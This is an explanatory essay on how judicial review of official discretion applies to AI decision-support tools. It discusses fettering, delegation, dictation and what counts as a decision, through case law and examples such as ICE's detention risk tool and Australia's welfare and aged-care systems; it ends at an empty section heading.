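# What judicial review of official discretion requires of AI decision support

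## What do courts review when officials use discretion?

Administrative law governs how public authorities deal with the people subject to them. Much of it concerns discretion, a legal power to choose between lawful outcomes in a case. A statute gives this power to a named official or body. For example, it may let an immigration officer grant or refuse a visa, or let a benefits official waive the recovery of an overpayment. In judicial review, a court checks that such a decision was lawful, fair and reasoned, without making the decision itself.

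Officials increasingly use decision support tools, software that scores, sorts, summarises, recommends or drafts for an official who formally decides. When the UK's National Audit Office surveyed government bodies in 2024, AI was not yet in wide use, but 70% of them were piloting it and planning to use it. Lord Sales, a UK Supreme Court judge, cited this figure in *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025), a lecture to government lawyers. Most of the legal questions in the lecture concern rules, advisers and subordinates, and predate the software.

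### Discretion, rules and guidelines

Legislatures delegate choices because they cannot make them all in advance. A statute on visitor visas can list the documents an applicant must send, but not every good reason for a journey or every honest explanation for an odd bank statement, so it leaves those judgments to an officer. Under a common definition from the Supreme Court of Canada's immigration case *Baker v. Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration)* (1999), discretion exists where the law does not dictate a specific outcome, or where the decision-maker has a choice of options within limits set by statute. Even a power that looks unlimited on paper has implied limits, according to *The Judge Over Your Shoulder* (2022), the Government Legal Department's handbook on judicial review for British civil servants. An official must use the power reasonably and for the purpose behind it.

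A binding rule, by contrast, leaves the officer no choice once the facts are established. If the law requires an officer to refuse anyone who presents a forged passport, the officer must find out whether the passport is forged and, if it is, refuse the person.

A guideline sits between the two. It is a non-binding policy that tells officials how to use their discretion. "Normally refuse an applicant who has used false documents before" is a guideline if the officer remains free to grant the visa anyway. Canada's Federal Court of Appeal explained in the refugee case *Thamotharem* (2007) that an agency can issue guidelines without express statutory authority and adjust them based on daily experience, while formal rules may need outside approval and legislative drafting. Guidelines are more convenient for this reason, but they have less legal force. The Government of Canada's *Humanitarian and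 compassionate assessment* (2017), a page of instructions to immigration officers, states that guidelines do not bind officers in the way that the immigration statute and regulations do.

Guidelines exist because two officers with the same power and similar files may reach opposite results. Sales and Burnett (2021), in *R (A) v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, gave this as a main reason for policies, since guidance reduces "arbitrary or capricious differences of outcomes" where many officials exercise the same power in a stream of cases. Published guidance also lets people predict how an official will treat them. It can acquire some legal effect, because a person may have a legitimate expectation that the authority will follow its policy, and the authority must then justify a departure. But an official must still be willing to depart from the policy in a particular case, and one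 who applies it too rigidly unlawfully fetters the discretion. In *Agraira* (2013), the Supreme Court of Canada considered a minister's guidelines for deciding whether to grant relief in the national interest. It found them acceptable because they were not "a fixed and rigid code" and the minister did not have to apply them formulaically.

### What the court checks

The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Judicial review*, a guide for the public, describes judicial review as a challenge to the way an official made a decision "rather than the rights and wrongs of the conclusion reached". It is narrower than an appeal, which usually allows a higher body to replace a decision it considers wrong. This limit on judges is constitutional, because a judge who made the decision instead would be exercising a power that Parliament gave to the official.

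English lawyers group the grounds of review under three main heads, to which human rights law adds more.

Courts review legality by checking whether the official had the power, used it for its proper purpose, took relevant considerations into account and ignored irrelevant ones. The Government Legal Department describes a case in which Blackpool council refused to consider a new tenancy for a law firm because the firm had brought injury claims against the council. The council had the power to let its property, but a court quashed the refusal because punishing a litigant was not a proper use of that power.

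Procedural fairness concerns how the official treated the person, above all whether that person had a chance to be heard. For example, Home Office guidance set out when police may tell members of the public about a person's convictions for child sex offences. In an earlier round of the litigation that led to *R (A)*, a court held that guidance unlawful because it did not require the police to consider asking the person for representations first.

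Reasonableness is the hardest ground to win on. Under the classic English test, from the 1947 *Wednesbury* case, a court can interfere with a decision "so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could ever have come to it". Two reasonable officers may therefore disagree about the same file, and both decisions will stand. Courts examine a decision more closely when it interferes with a fundamental freedom. Claimants do sometimes win. A Mr Naidu was refused a business visitor visa because his application contained a false document, and he applied again with considerable new material. The second decision did not mention that material and relied only on the first refusal. The Court of Appeal held that it was irrational to decide the new application automatically on the basis of the old one. The Government Legal Department's account of the case does not mention software, but a badly used tool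 could easily reproduce the error.

Other legal systems divide the work up in their own ways:

- English courts apply the grounds above, mostly through judge-made law.
- Canadian courts generally presume that they should ask whether a decision was reasonable, with deference to the official and close attention to the reasons.
- Australian courts hold officials to the legal limits of their powers and leave the merits to the executive and to specialist tribunals.
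- United States federal courts set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise ...", in the words of the Administrative Procedure Act.
- The European Union's courts annul EU acts for lack of competence, serious procedural failings, breach of EU law or misuse of powers, and look for a manifest error where an institution has wide discretion.

### The record and the remedy

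To review how an official made a decision, a court needs to know what information the official had. The record is the documents and data that were before the decision-maker and that go to the reviewing court. American courts review the record that the agency compiled. Sales explains that English courts ordinarily don't order disclosure of documents or hear oral evidence, and instead rely on the authority's duty of candour, which requires it to explain fully all the facts relevant to the issues, including those that hurt its case. When an official used software to make a decision, what the court can review therefore depends largely on whether the authority kept the score, the summary and the first draft, and whether it told the court about them. Sales notes that engineers can build automated systems to leave a good audit trail, a fuller one than most human deliberation leaves.

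If the claimant wins, the court usually just quashes the decision, which means the law treats it as never having existed, and the authority decides again. Cornerstone Barristers' *Remedies in Judicial Review* (2026) explains that the Senior Courts Act 1981 allows the High Court to send the matter back to the authority after quashing. The same slides quote *Imam*, in which the Supreme Court said that a quashing order lets the authority use its own judgment in retaking the decision, whereas a mandatory order, which compels a particular act, makes the court "the primary actor". HMCTS's *Administrative Court Guide* (2022) shows that judges can also prohibit an act, declare the law, grant an injunction or occasionally award damages.

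An applicant who wins in court is therefore entitled only to a fresh decision by someone who actually exercises the discretion. The authority may lawfully refuse again, provided it reaches that decision properly.

### Five things a tool may do

The term "automated decision-making" causes some confusion because British usage often covers both software that decides and software that helps an official decide. Local Government Lawyer, reporting on a planned Law Commission project, quotes a definition that includes decisions "made by or for public bodies" using algorithms and AI. The difference between deciding and helping matters for discretion. In full automation, software produces a legally effective decision without an official taking part in the individual case. With decision support, an official considers the output and formally decides. Sales distinguishes systems with a human "in the loop",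 who actively decides with the software's help, from those where the human is out of the loop or "over the loop", supervising the system without taking part in individual cases. On that test, a decision is still automated even if a manager reviews monthly error statistics.

Decision support covers different jobs, and one application can involve all of them. Suppose a woman applies for a visa to attend her brother's wedding. Four years ago an officer refused her because a bank letter in her file was false. This time she sends statements obtained directly from the bank and a letter in which the agent who prepared the old application admits to the forgery. Suppose also that the law lets an officer grant the visa if satisfied that she is a genuine visitor.

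The first tool compares her data with past cases and gives her a risk score of 82 out of 100, largely because of the old refusal. Many such tools use machine learning, which finds patterns in existing data and applies them to new cases, so the score reflects how applications like hers turned out. The agent's letter doesn't affect the score because the software has no field for it. An officer who treats the score as a finding about the woman herself is no longer exercising judgment.

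A second tool performs triage, which means sorting cases into streams that get different speed or scrutiny before anyone decides them. Cases scoring above 70 go to a slow queue labelled "high risk", and those below 30 go to a queue where officers spend a few minutes on each file. Sales gives two British examples: a Home Office visa tool whose risk ratings significantly affected outcomes, and an algorithm the Department for Work and Pensions used to select benefit claims to investigate. Nobody has formally decided the wedding guest's case at this stage, but the sorting has already set how much attention her file will get and what label it will carry, and no officer made those choices with her case in mind.

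Next the software reduces her sixty pages to half a page. The summary mentions the false bank letter but leaves out the agent's confession. This may be the most awkward stage for a court, because the officer can study the summary carefully and still never consider the woman's main argument. Summaries written by people carry the same risk, and there is already law on them. In a case about a ban on a herbal substance, the Court of Appeal accepted that a minister need not read every paper and may rely on a summary, provided, as the Government Legal Department puts it, that the summary contains the material facts, which the woman's summary does not.

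The fourth output is a recommendation to refuse. An officer who clicks the button to accept it may have weighed the file and agreed, which is unobjectionable. The same click could also come from an officer who approved it without independent judgment, which is rubber-stamping, or who relied on it more than its reliability warrants, which psychologists call automation bias.

Last, the software drafts a refusal letter stating that the officer "carefully considered all the evidence", and the officer signs it. Reasons are supposed to show how the decision-maker reasoned, but these describe, in fluent and legally tidy prose, a weighing of evidence that may not have happened.

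The outputs also depend on one another. If the 82 produced the label, and the recommendation and the draft both drew on the label, the officer sees what look like several separate warnings about this applicant, but they all stem from one refusal four years ago. An official who would resist any single output might not resist all of them together.

### Why the older law comes first

*The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) explains that since February 2026, Article 22C of the UK's data protection regulation has given people rights over significant decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data, including a right to human intervention. Those safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even where AI materially influenced the result. As of December 2025, the law firm HSF Kramer (2025) had found no specific legal framework in the UK for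 the state's use of automated decision-making about private citizens. If an officer really did decide the wedding guest's case, the guest would therefore have to rely mainly on the general law of judicial review.

The law on subordinates and guidelines is the obvious starting point, because AI decision support takes over work that they already did. Junior staff have long summarised files, recommended outcomes and drafted letters. A scoring formula works much like a guideline, because it fixes in advance which facts count and how heavily. In each case, courts ask whether the person who holds the power used it. Oxford Law Blogs (2017) carried an optimistic version of this argument, in which machine learning resembles the machines that officials have long used for weights and measurements and fits within prevailing law. That comparison overlooks the tool's ability to recommend what an official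 should do about a person, which a weighing scale lacks.

Others doubt that existing doctrines can be adapted to automated decisions. *Algorithmic Decision-Making and Legality* (Bateman, 2019) points out that public law assumes clear reasons and a responsible human being, and concludes that lawyers should be sceptical of automating statutory powers until algorithms meet those standards. *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government* (Butler, 2025) finds that the English law on delegation within government has serious difficulty accommodating algorithms. *The application of judicial review doctrines to automated administration* (Sinclair, 2025) examines five English doctrines and finds that some adapt well, while others clash with what the technology can deliver. These objections are strongest against full automation, where no human makes the decision. Decision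 support keeps a human decision-maker, at least on paper, so the older cases remain usable, but courts must also ask how much that person did.

Unlike a human assistant, a single AI tool repeats the same error across thousands of cases. A careless caseworker's mistakes affect only that person's files, and other caseworkers make different mistakes. Williams (2021), in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making*, lists "the scalability of errors" among the challenges for the field. A bad guideline also spreads error, but officials can read it and notice that it makes no sense for the person in front of them.

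English courts have already dealt with a fixed method that caused errors in many cases. The method for calculating Universal Credit, the main British welfare benefit, produced large swings in monthly payments when a payday fell on a weekend or bank holiday. A handful of claimants brought a challenge, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal held that the minister's refusal to fix the problem was irrational. Those claimants could see the swings in their own payments, but a visa applicant with one refusal letter can't see a pattern. Sales also observes that the Administrative Court has no formal process for examining claims about the same algorithm together. If a court quashes the woman's refusal, the other refusals still stand, and her application goes back to an office where she will score 82 again unless someone has changed the software.

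## When is a rule too rigid?

The visa office that scored the wedding guest at 82 could save a lot of time by refusing everyone who scores above 70. Whether it may do so depends on how rigid a policy can be before it fetters the officers' discretion. Judges set the limits in disputes over a wharf, gas cylinders, refugee hearings and late tax forms, and most of those limits apply to scores with little adjustment.

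### The test in the cases

In *R v Port of London Authority, ex parte Kynoch* (1919), a company that owned land beside the Thames wanted to build a deep-water wharf. The port authority refused permission because Parliament had given the authority itself the job of providing such facilities. The English Court of Appeal upheld the refusal because the authority had first considered the company's case on its merits. Lord Justice Bankes said that a public body may adopt a policy for proper reasons, tell applicants what it is, hear them, and then refuse them unless their case is exceptional. But it may not decide in advance to refuse to hear any application of a particular kind, whoever makes it.

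The House of Lords applied this to a fixed threshold in *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1970). The government could pay grants towards new industrial plant, normally 20% of the cost, but had a rule against paying them on any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each, so the rule denied it roughly £800,000 in grants. Lord Reid held that the rule was lawful. A ministry with many similar applications may develop a policy "so precise that it could well be called a rule", provided it is "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say". It need not hold an oral hearing, and the officials had met the requirement by carefully considering everything the company put to them.

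Lord Reid also thought that an authority might sometimes have to listen to an argument that the policy itself should change. Viscount Dilhorne agreed with the result but found it rather pointless to make officials consider applications that the policy was bound to defeat. His objection was reasonable for cylinders, because the company had bought about 200,000 of them, all much alike, and once officials had considered one there was little to add about the rest. Visa applicants differ in ways that matter to the decision, so a duty to listen is worth more to them.

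The Canadian cases show that an official who has listened must also be free to depart from the policy. In *Thamotharem*, a guideline from the refugee board set a standard order of questioning in which the claimant's lawyer did not go first. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld it because board members could change the order in exceptional circumstances. In *Stemijon* (2011), companies that had filed tax forms late asked for relief from the penalties. An official considered only the situations listed in a policy circular and refused. The same court held that the official had fettered the discretion, because the statute contained no such list. McCann's *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State* quotes the central point, that when the law grants discretion of a certain scope, a decision-maker "cannot, in a binding way, cut down that scope". The companies still lost, because they had offered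 nothing that could have justified relief.

Under these cases, an official may start from a firm policy, even a numerical one, but must then read what the applicant has sent, consider whether it is a reason to decide differently, and be able to act on that conclusion. An officer whose screen offers only a "refuse" button fails this test, even if they read every letter carefully.

### The case for firm rules

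Firm rules make decisions even more consistent and predictable than guidelines do, and they are quicker to apply than individual judgment. In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the US Supreme Court accepted for these reasons a rule that replaced case-by-case findings.

Carmen Campbell, a former hotel maid with back trouble and high blood pressure, applied for disability benefits. To qualify, she had to be unable to do her old job or any other work that existed in significant numbers in the national economy. The agency used to call vocational experts to testify about available jobs, and they sometimes gave different answers for similar claimants. In 1978 it introduced a grid instead. An administrative judge made findings about the claimant's physical capacity, age, education and work experience, and the grid determined whether the claimant was "disabled" or "not disabled" based on those findings.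 Campbell lost under the grid and argued that the agency should have identified specific jobs that she could do.

The Supreme Court upheld the grid, even though the statute required a decision on the evidence in each case. Congress had given the agency power to make regulations, and the agency had used that power publicly, so the grid could bind its judges in a way that a guideline cannot. The number of light jobs in the United States, which the grid settled, is also the same for every claimant, so the agency gained nothing by proving it again at each hearing. The judge still had to decide what Campbell herself could do, and claimants could bring evidence that the grid did not fit them.

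A visa office could use a similar rule for general facts, such as which documents a particular country issues. But whether this woman will go home after the wedding is an individual question that the statute leaves to the officer. *Heckler* gives little support for answering it with a risk score based on data about other people.

### One score, three designs

Suppose the visa office has no power to make binding rules of its own, and is choosing between three ways to use the score.

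If the software automatically refuses every application scoring above 70, the wedding guest receives a refusal letter and nobody reads the agent's confession. Unless a statute authorises it, this is unlawful under *Kynoch* and *British Oxygen*, however accurate the score may be. The managers may have chosen 70 carefully, but they were considering applicants in general.

The office might instead refuse above 70 with listed exceptions, such as medical emergencies, official invitations and parents travelling with a sick child. An agent's forgery is not on the list, so an officer must still refuse in that case, even though the system appears much more flexible now that an officer looks at each file. This is close to what went wrong in *Stemijon*. The people who write such a list can include only the reasons they foresee, and the discretion exists for the reasons they don't. Adding "or any other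 good reason" would probably make the design lawful, as long as officers felt free to use it.

In the last design, the score of 82 is only advice, and the officer may depart from it for any reason relevant to the statute. An officer who believes the confession and the new bank statements can grant the visa. This design is lawful, but office practice can turn the advice into a fixed rule. If granting a visa to someone who scores above 70 requires a two-page justification and a manager's signature, while refusing it takes one click, busy officers may soon treat 70 as a cut-off.

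### How a tool takes discretion from officials

McCann argues that an algorithm never holds discretion, because exercising discretion means reasoning about the relevant factors in one person's circumstances and taking responsibility for the result. The designers of a fixed program have already settled its answers, and adding randomness varies those answers without adding judgment. When a statute calls for discretion, the people working with the software must therefore supply it.

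The software can make that harder for them. It may compress an application before an officer reads it, and someone's choice about what to leave out is a choice of policy, often an unnoticed one. Managers may also set a workload that officers can meet only by accepting the tool's answers. McCann compares this with Canadian rulings on tribunals, whose members may discuss a case with colleagues but must not come under compulsion to do so. By analogy, an agency should not make officers use a tool unless the legislature has directed it. (An officer who refuses because someone without the power gave the order makes a separate error, dictation.)

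McCann also describes a lawful use, in an imaginary animal shelter. Software reads adoption forms and recommends approval, rejection or further review. An employee examines the points the software highlighted, looks through the rest of the form for any reason to disagree, finds none and follows the recommendation. McCann concludes that the employee exercised discretion. That seems right, but the example assumes that the employee looked through the rest of the form, and in a real dispute the two sides would be arguing about whether that happened.

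McCann's claim that fixed instructions amount to fettering is strongest against full automation. *British Oxygen* permits written guidelines, which are also fixed in advance. For advisory tools, the more useful part of the argument concerns the office that uses the software. Litigants have started to make such arguments, including a fettering claim about automated triage in the Canadian case *Mehrara*.

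### A detention tool that stopped recommending release

ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, arrests people the government wants to deport. Under the statute, it "may" detain many of them or release them while their cases continue, and officers are supposed to consider whether each person is dangerous or likely to abscond. From 2013, officers had the help of a risk tool that could recommend release on recognizance (on a promise to return), release on bond, detention without bond, or referral to a supervisor. According to *Disappearance of discretionary detention*, the tool was originally meant to strongly discourage officers from detaining low-risk people.

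ICE removed the bond recommendation from its risk tool around 2015 and the release recommendation in mid-2017. The tool could still classify someone as low risk, but it could no longer recommend release. An ICE spokesman confirmed the 2017 change to Reuters and said that officers could always override a recommendation to detain, according to The Daily Beast's *Is ICE's 'Risk Tool' Sentencing Innocents to COVID-19 Death?* The New York Civil Liberties Union's complaint (NYCLU, 2020) alleged that ICE's New York office treated such recommendations as effectively binding.

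Judge Hellerstein (2020), in *Velesaca v. Decker*, relied on an analysis of ICE's own data by David Hausman, a political scientist. These were the results for the New York office:

| | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| All cases: released | 2,227 of 13,532 (16%) | 109 of 6,788 (under 2%) |
| All cases: bond set | 1,719 of 13,532 (13%) | 4 of 6,901 (under 0.1%) |
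| Low-risk people: released or bond set | 409 of 874 (47%) | 12 of 322 (4%) |

The government denied having a policy of releasing nobody. It argued that people kept the discretion because a supervisor made every final decision after using the tool. It also pointed out that most of those arrested had criminal convictions or pending charges, and that officers had been departing from the tool's recommendations more often than before. Officers could do that and still release almost nobody, however, and Hellerstein answered that none of the government's points explained such an abrupt change in 2017.

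The judge acknowledged that a duty to decide individually leaves room for "reasonable presumptions and generic rules", a phrase from the Supreme Court's *Reno v. Flores* (1993). But both sides accepted that a blanket policy of refusing release would be unlawful, at least without formal rule-making, so the dispute was about whether the office had such a policy. American courts often infer a policy from conduct. Hellerstein cited a case about a telecommunications regulator that had used its schedule of fines in over 300 cases and claimed to have departed from it in only 8. In the New York case, he gave the release figures more weight than a senior official's sworn statement that officers considered each person individually.

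In March 2020 Hellerstein ordered the office not to apply any practice stricter than those it had used before June 2017. The order was a preliminary injunction, based on what the detainees were likely to prove, and it did not decide how much the altered tool had contributed. The figures can't isolate the software's effect, because ICE changed the software and the office's release practice at about the same time, and both changes may have followed from a decision to detain more people.

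ICE appealed and then withdrew the appeal. NYCLU told the court in a motion that December that ICE was still using the altered tool and had not identified any substantive policy or practice to change. The parties held settlement talks in 2021, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*. The order covered only New York, but *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) describes a national system in which ICE detained more than 350,000 people a year.

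### When Parliament changed one word

In Australia, officials fettered a discretion they apparently didn't know they had. Unemployed people there must do tasks such as applying for jobs and attending appointments to keep their income support. Until April 2022, the law provided that the decision-maker "must" reduce or cancel the payment of anyone who persistently failed to do these tasks without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then replaced "must" with "may", so officials also had to decide whether the penalty was an appropriate response to the failure. For example, someone who missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day might deserve to keep the payment.

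The software still cancelled the payment automatically once an official had decided that the person had no reasonable excuse and recorded the failure. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that these cancellations were unlawful and had affected 964 people by the time the employment department paused them in July 2024. Each of those people faced four weeks without payment and then had to reapply.

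The human in the loop made a real judgment, but it was about the excuse. Neither the official nor the program considered whether to cancel. The law allowed the department to use computer programs to make decisions and treated the results as decisions of the department's head. But on the Ombudsman's reasoning, permission to automate a decision did not remove the new discretion. A program that tried to weigh each person's circumstances would raise a harder question, because the courts have not yet settled whether a person must exercise every discretion, as the Ombudsman's guidance to agencies notes.

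The error arose because the department believed that the amendment reflected existing practice and would require no changes. Its policy staff thought the lawyers understood how the automated process worked, and the lawyers thought the policy staff understood the amendment. Routine quality checks did not detect the error. An ombudsman's opinion, unlike a court's judgment, is not binding, but the department accepted every recommendation (DEWR, *Secretary's statement in response to the Ombudsman's report*, 2025).

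### Removing the discretion by law

Before April 2022, the same software could cancel the same payments without fettering discretion, because the law left officials no choice once they had rejected the excuse. A legislature can avoid the problem by removing the discretion. Australia has done something close to this in aged care.

Since November 2025, assessors have entered information about an older person's health and circumstances into the Integrated Assessment Tool, which decides how much government-funded help that person gets at home. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* says the tool uses a rules-based algorithm. The health department insists that the tool is not AI and, according to HelloCare (2025), says it follows a process set out in the Aged Care Rules 2025.

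Assessors cannot override the tool's result, even when they think it is clinically wrong. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that people made 989 requests for review between November 2025 and early June 2026, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old system. Of the 606 requests the department had finalised, it affirmed the original decision in 92 and changed or set it aside in 132. Most of the others ended without a ruling on the merits, many because the person withdrew. These figures suggest the tool makes a substantial number of mistakes, but they don't establish its error rate, because people who ask for a review are likely to have unusually strong complaints.

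An older person who disagrees with a classification has no obvious fettering claim, because the assessor has no discretion over the result. She can't simply argue that her case is different and the assessor should have been willing to listen. She could still argue that the assessor entered the wrong facts, that the department misapplied its rules, or that the rules go beyond what the Aged Care Act permits.

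The department argues that standardisation shares limited funds consistently and equitably, which is much like the argument for the disability grid in *Heckler*. But the grid settled a general question about jobs, and claimants could show that it didn't fit them. The aged-care tool converts findings about an individual into their level of support, and the assessor cannot set it aside when it fits badly.

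When a legislature removes discretion openly, voters and members of parliament can at least see who made the choice and argue about it. Australia's removal of discretion was only partly open. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, a Senate inquiry heard that the decision to drop the override was made in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. Yet HelloCare found that the department's May 2025 guide still allowed assessors to adjust results.

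The Senate has since voted to restore the override. The bill would let qualified assessors overturn a result that underestimates a person's needs or priority, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. The governing Labor party opposed it, and Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, reports that the minister promised a mechanism of the government's own. The department then allowed assessors to reopen and amend an assessment, a change that sector experts call a workaround, according to The Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. Assessors can now correct the inputs, but the algorithm still determines the classification, so an assessor who has entered every fact correctly has no honest way to change the result.

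In a report on 26 October 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that current law gives assessors no authority to replace the tool's decisions, but concluded that the department had administered the system unreasonably (EconoTimes, *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions*, 2026). The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's clinical results were correct. The Ombudsman recommended legislation to let officials replace a decision that is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. A Senate committee made a similar call in November (Yesil, *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*, 2026). The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027.

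## When has an official handed over the decision?

An official can hand over a decision to another person as well as to a rule. Suppose the visa office has no policy on scores above 70, and its software lets officers grant any application. The officer handling the wedding guest's file sees "recommend refusal" on the screen, signs the refusal and opens the next file. A court would still ask whether the officer decided anything or only signed a conclusion that came from somewhere else.

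### The person named in the statute

When a statute gives a power to a particular official or body, nobody else may exercise it unless the law allows that. In *Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953), local boards had the power to discipline dock workers, and the London board had left suspensions to its port manager. The English Court of Appeal held that the manager's suspensions had no legal effect. The board could not delegate the power, and for the same reason it could not make the suspensions valid by approving them afterwards.

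Government departments could hardly work if this rule applied strictly to ministers, because statutes give them thousands of powers. The main exception comes from *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943). During the war, an assistant secretary handled the requisition of a food company's factory and signed the notice, using a power that in practice belonged to a minister. The company objected that the minister had never considered the matter. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Greene said that ministers' functions are so "multifarious" that no minister could attend to all of them personally. Officials act under the minister's authority, and the law treats their decisions as the minister's own. The minister answers to Parliament for those decisions, and for giving the work to an official too junior to do it.

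The exception has limits. In *Oladehinde* (1990), the House of Lords let immigration inspectors make deportation decisions for the Home Secretary, but only if the work suited their grade and experience. A statute can also require the minister to consider a case personally. In *R v Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held that the Secretary of State had to consider personally whether to detain someone without trial in Northern Ireland. A junior minister had made the 1973 order against the Irish republican Gerry Adams, so his detention was unlawful, and the court quashed his convictions for trying to escape.

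### Can software act for a minister?

Lord Greene's practical argument seems to apply well to software. A department that handles millions of claims can't give each one to a senior official, and a minister could answer to Parliament for a bad program much as they would for a badly chosen clerk.

*Carltona* is about "responsible officials". The law can attribute an assistant secretary's decision to the minister because the assistant secretary actually made a decision. That person could read the file, notice something odd, ask a superior and later explain the result. A scoring program applies a formula, and the people who wrote it may work for a contractor and know nothing about the case.

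Parliament has sometimes expressly authorised decisions by computer. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows benefit decisions to be made by one of the minister's officers or by a computer "for whose operation such an officer is responsible". The reference to computers would be unnecessary if *Carltona* already covered them. This isn't conclusive, because legislators often include provisions to remove doubt, but it suggests that a department without such a provision takes a risk when it lets software decide alone.

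With decision support, the officer who signs acts for the minister, so *Carltona* applies as usual. The software has the role of a clerk who prepares the file. *Carltona* is therefore usually an answer to the objection that the minister never saw the wedding guest's application, but not to the objection that the officer never decided it.

### Taking someone else's answer

The English High Court dealt with dictation, which means deciding on the orders of someone who lacks the power to decide, in *H Lavender & Son Ltd v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970). A company wanted to dig gravel on good farmland in Surrey, and the housing minister had the power to decide its planning appeal. He explained in his decision letter that his policy was to refuse permission on such land if the Minister of Agriculture objected. The Minister of Agriculture did object, so the housing minister refused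 permission.

The court quashed the refusal. The housing minister could have a policy of protecting farmland, and he could consult his colleague and give the reply great weight. But under this policy the colleague's objection settled the matter, so the effective decision came from a minister who had no power over planning appeals. The housing minister had bound himself to follow the objection, without anyone ordering him to.

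*Lavender* is therefore useful for software, which has no authority to give orders. If an office tells its officers to refuse any applicant the model doesn't rate as low risk, whoever built the model and chose its threshold is in effect making the decision. The European Union's highest court reached a similar result under data protection law in its ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that the agency's score could count as the decision when a lender drew strongly on it. An officer who treats the rating as one expert opinion, and sometimes disagrees with it, has kept the decision, as the housing minister should have done.

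*Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954) involved pressure from a superior. Joseph Accardi asked the US government to suspend his deportation. The Attorney General had made regulations that left the decision to an appeal board, which was to use its own judgment. He then announced a plan to deport a number of "unsavory characters", and Accardi alleged that his name was on a confidential list that had reached the board before it turned him down. The US Supreme Court held that while the regulations stood, the Attorney General could not bypass the board or dictate its decision, and that Accardi was entitled to a chance to prove his allegation.

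He got that chance but lost, because the trial judge believed the board members' testimony that they had made up their own minds. The Supreme Court upheld that finding in 1955. A decision can therefore be lawful even if the decision-maker received a list of names or risk scores, and the court has to ask how the decision-maker used it.

### Deciding without looking

An official who takes orders from nobody can still fail to decide properly by not considering the material. *Morgan v. United States* (1936) began when the US Secretary of Agriculture set maximum rates for firms that sold livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The statute required a full hearing, and the firms alleged that the Secretary had neither heard nor read the evidence and arguments, relying instead on what his staff told him. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear", and the Supreme Court held that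 the allegation, if true, would invalidate the order.

Hughes did not mean that literally. An examiner could take the evidence, and competent subordinates could sift and analyse it, but the person who made the decision had to consider the evidence and argument and reach a conclusion on them. Under this rule a software summary is acceptable in principle, because the software is doing sifting that a subordinate could do. An officer who reads only the words "recommend refusal" has considered no evidence. *Morgan* rested on a statutory right to a full hearing, and courts don't demand as much for every routine visa. It therefore gives the wedding guest a useful argument but no certainty of winning.

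In the English case about the herbal remedy, which allowed a minister to rely on a summary if it contained the material facts, the government also suggested that whatever department officials knew should count as the minister's knowledge. Lord Justice Sedley rejected this because it would let a minister decide a matter while knowing nothing about it. By the same reasoning, an agency can't claim that an officer knows about the agent's confession just because a scanned copy is in the case management system.

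### A letter that nobody meant to send

In those cases somebody had made a decision, but in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) the Australian courts had to determine whether there was a decision at all.

Mr Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office a large sum in tax and interest, and had asked it to cancel the interest. In December 2014 an officer keyed information into a system of template letters. The system produced a letter in a deputy commissioner's name, agreeing to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43 by the end of January. The letter said this figure included the estimated interest. The officer did not check the letter before it went out. Mr Pintarich paid on time, but the tax office later told him the letter was a mistake and he still owed the interest.

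He argued that the letter was, or recorded, a decision to cancel the interest. Two of the three judges in the Full Federal Court disagreed. They said a decision generally requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process, and some outward sign of that conclusion. The letter was an outward sign, but no one at the tax office had concluded that the interest should be cancelled, so there was no decision. The High Court refused him leave to appeal.

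Justice Kerr dissented. He wrote that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static", because technology has changed how officials make decisions, and some or all of the process may now happen without human mental input. He thought it would undermine basic principles of administrative law if an authority could disown a letter for which it was plainly responsible. He based his view on what the tax office had done and how it would look to the person who received the letter.

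On the majority's view, a person who receives a favourable machine-generated letter can lose its benefit if the authority shows that no human intended it. The authority holds most of the evidence on that point, and the person may already have borrowed money or turned down another offer, relying on the letter. Kerr's view would have let Mr Pintarich keep what the letter gave him.

The majority's view is more helpful to some people whose applications are refused. If nobody reached the conclusion in an automatic refusal, the applicant can argue that the application is still undecided and ask a court to order a real decision. But Australian review legislation is built largely around "decisions", so the authority may reply that there is nothing to review. Kerr would treat the refusal as a decision and let the court examine whether it was lawful.

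The majority's approach has some merit, because a typing error or software fault should not easily cancel a large tax debt that no official chose to cancel, leaving other taxpayers to bear the cost. Still, the tax office could have read its letter before sending it, and Mr Pintarich could not inspect the template system. It seems fairer to put the risk on the party that could have prevented the mistake, at least where the other party has acted on the letter.

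For decision support, the majority's test is also fairly easy to pass. An officer who clicks "refuse" after three seconds' thought has still reached some sort of conclusion. *Pintarich* is about whether a decision exists, and has little on how good the thinking was. The test could matter more for what the software adds. Suppose the officer decides to refuse the wedding guest, and the template inserts a sentence barring her from applying again for five years. On the majority's reasoning, nobody decided to impose the ban, although the officer did decide to refuse her.

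### One question for over a thousand grants

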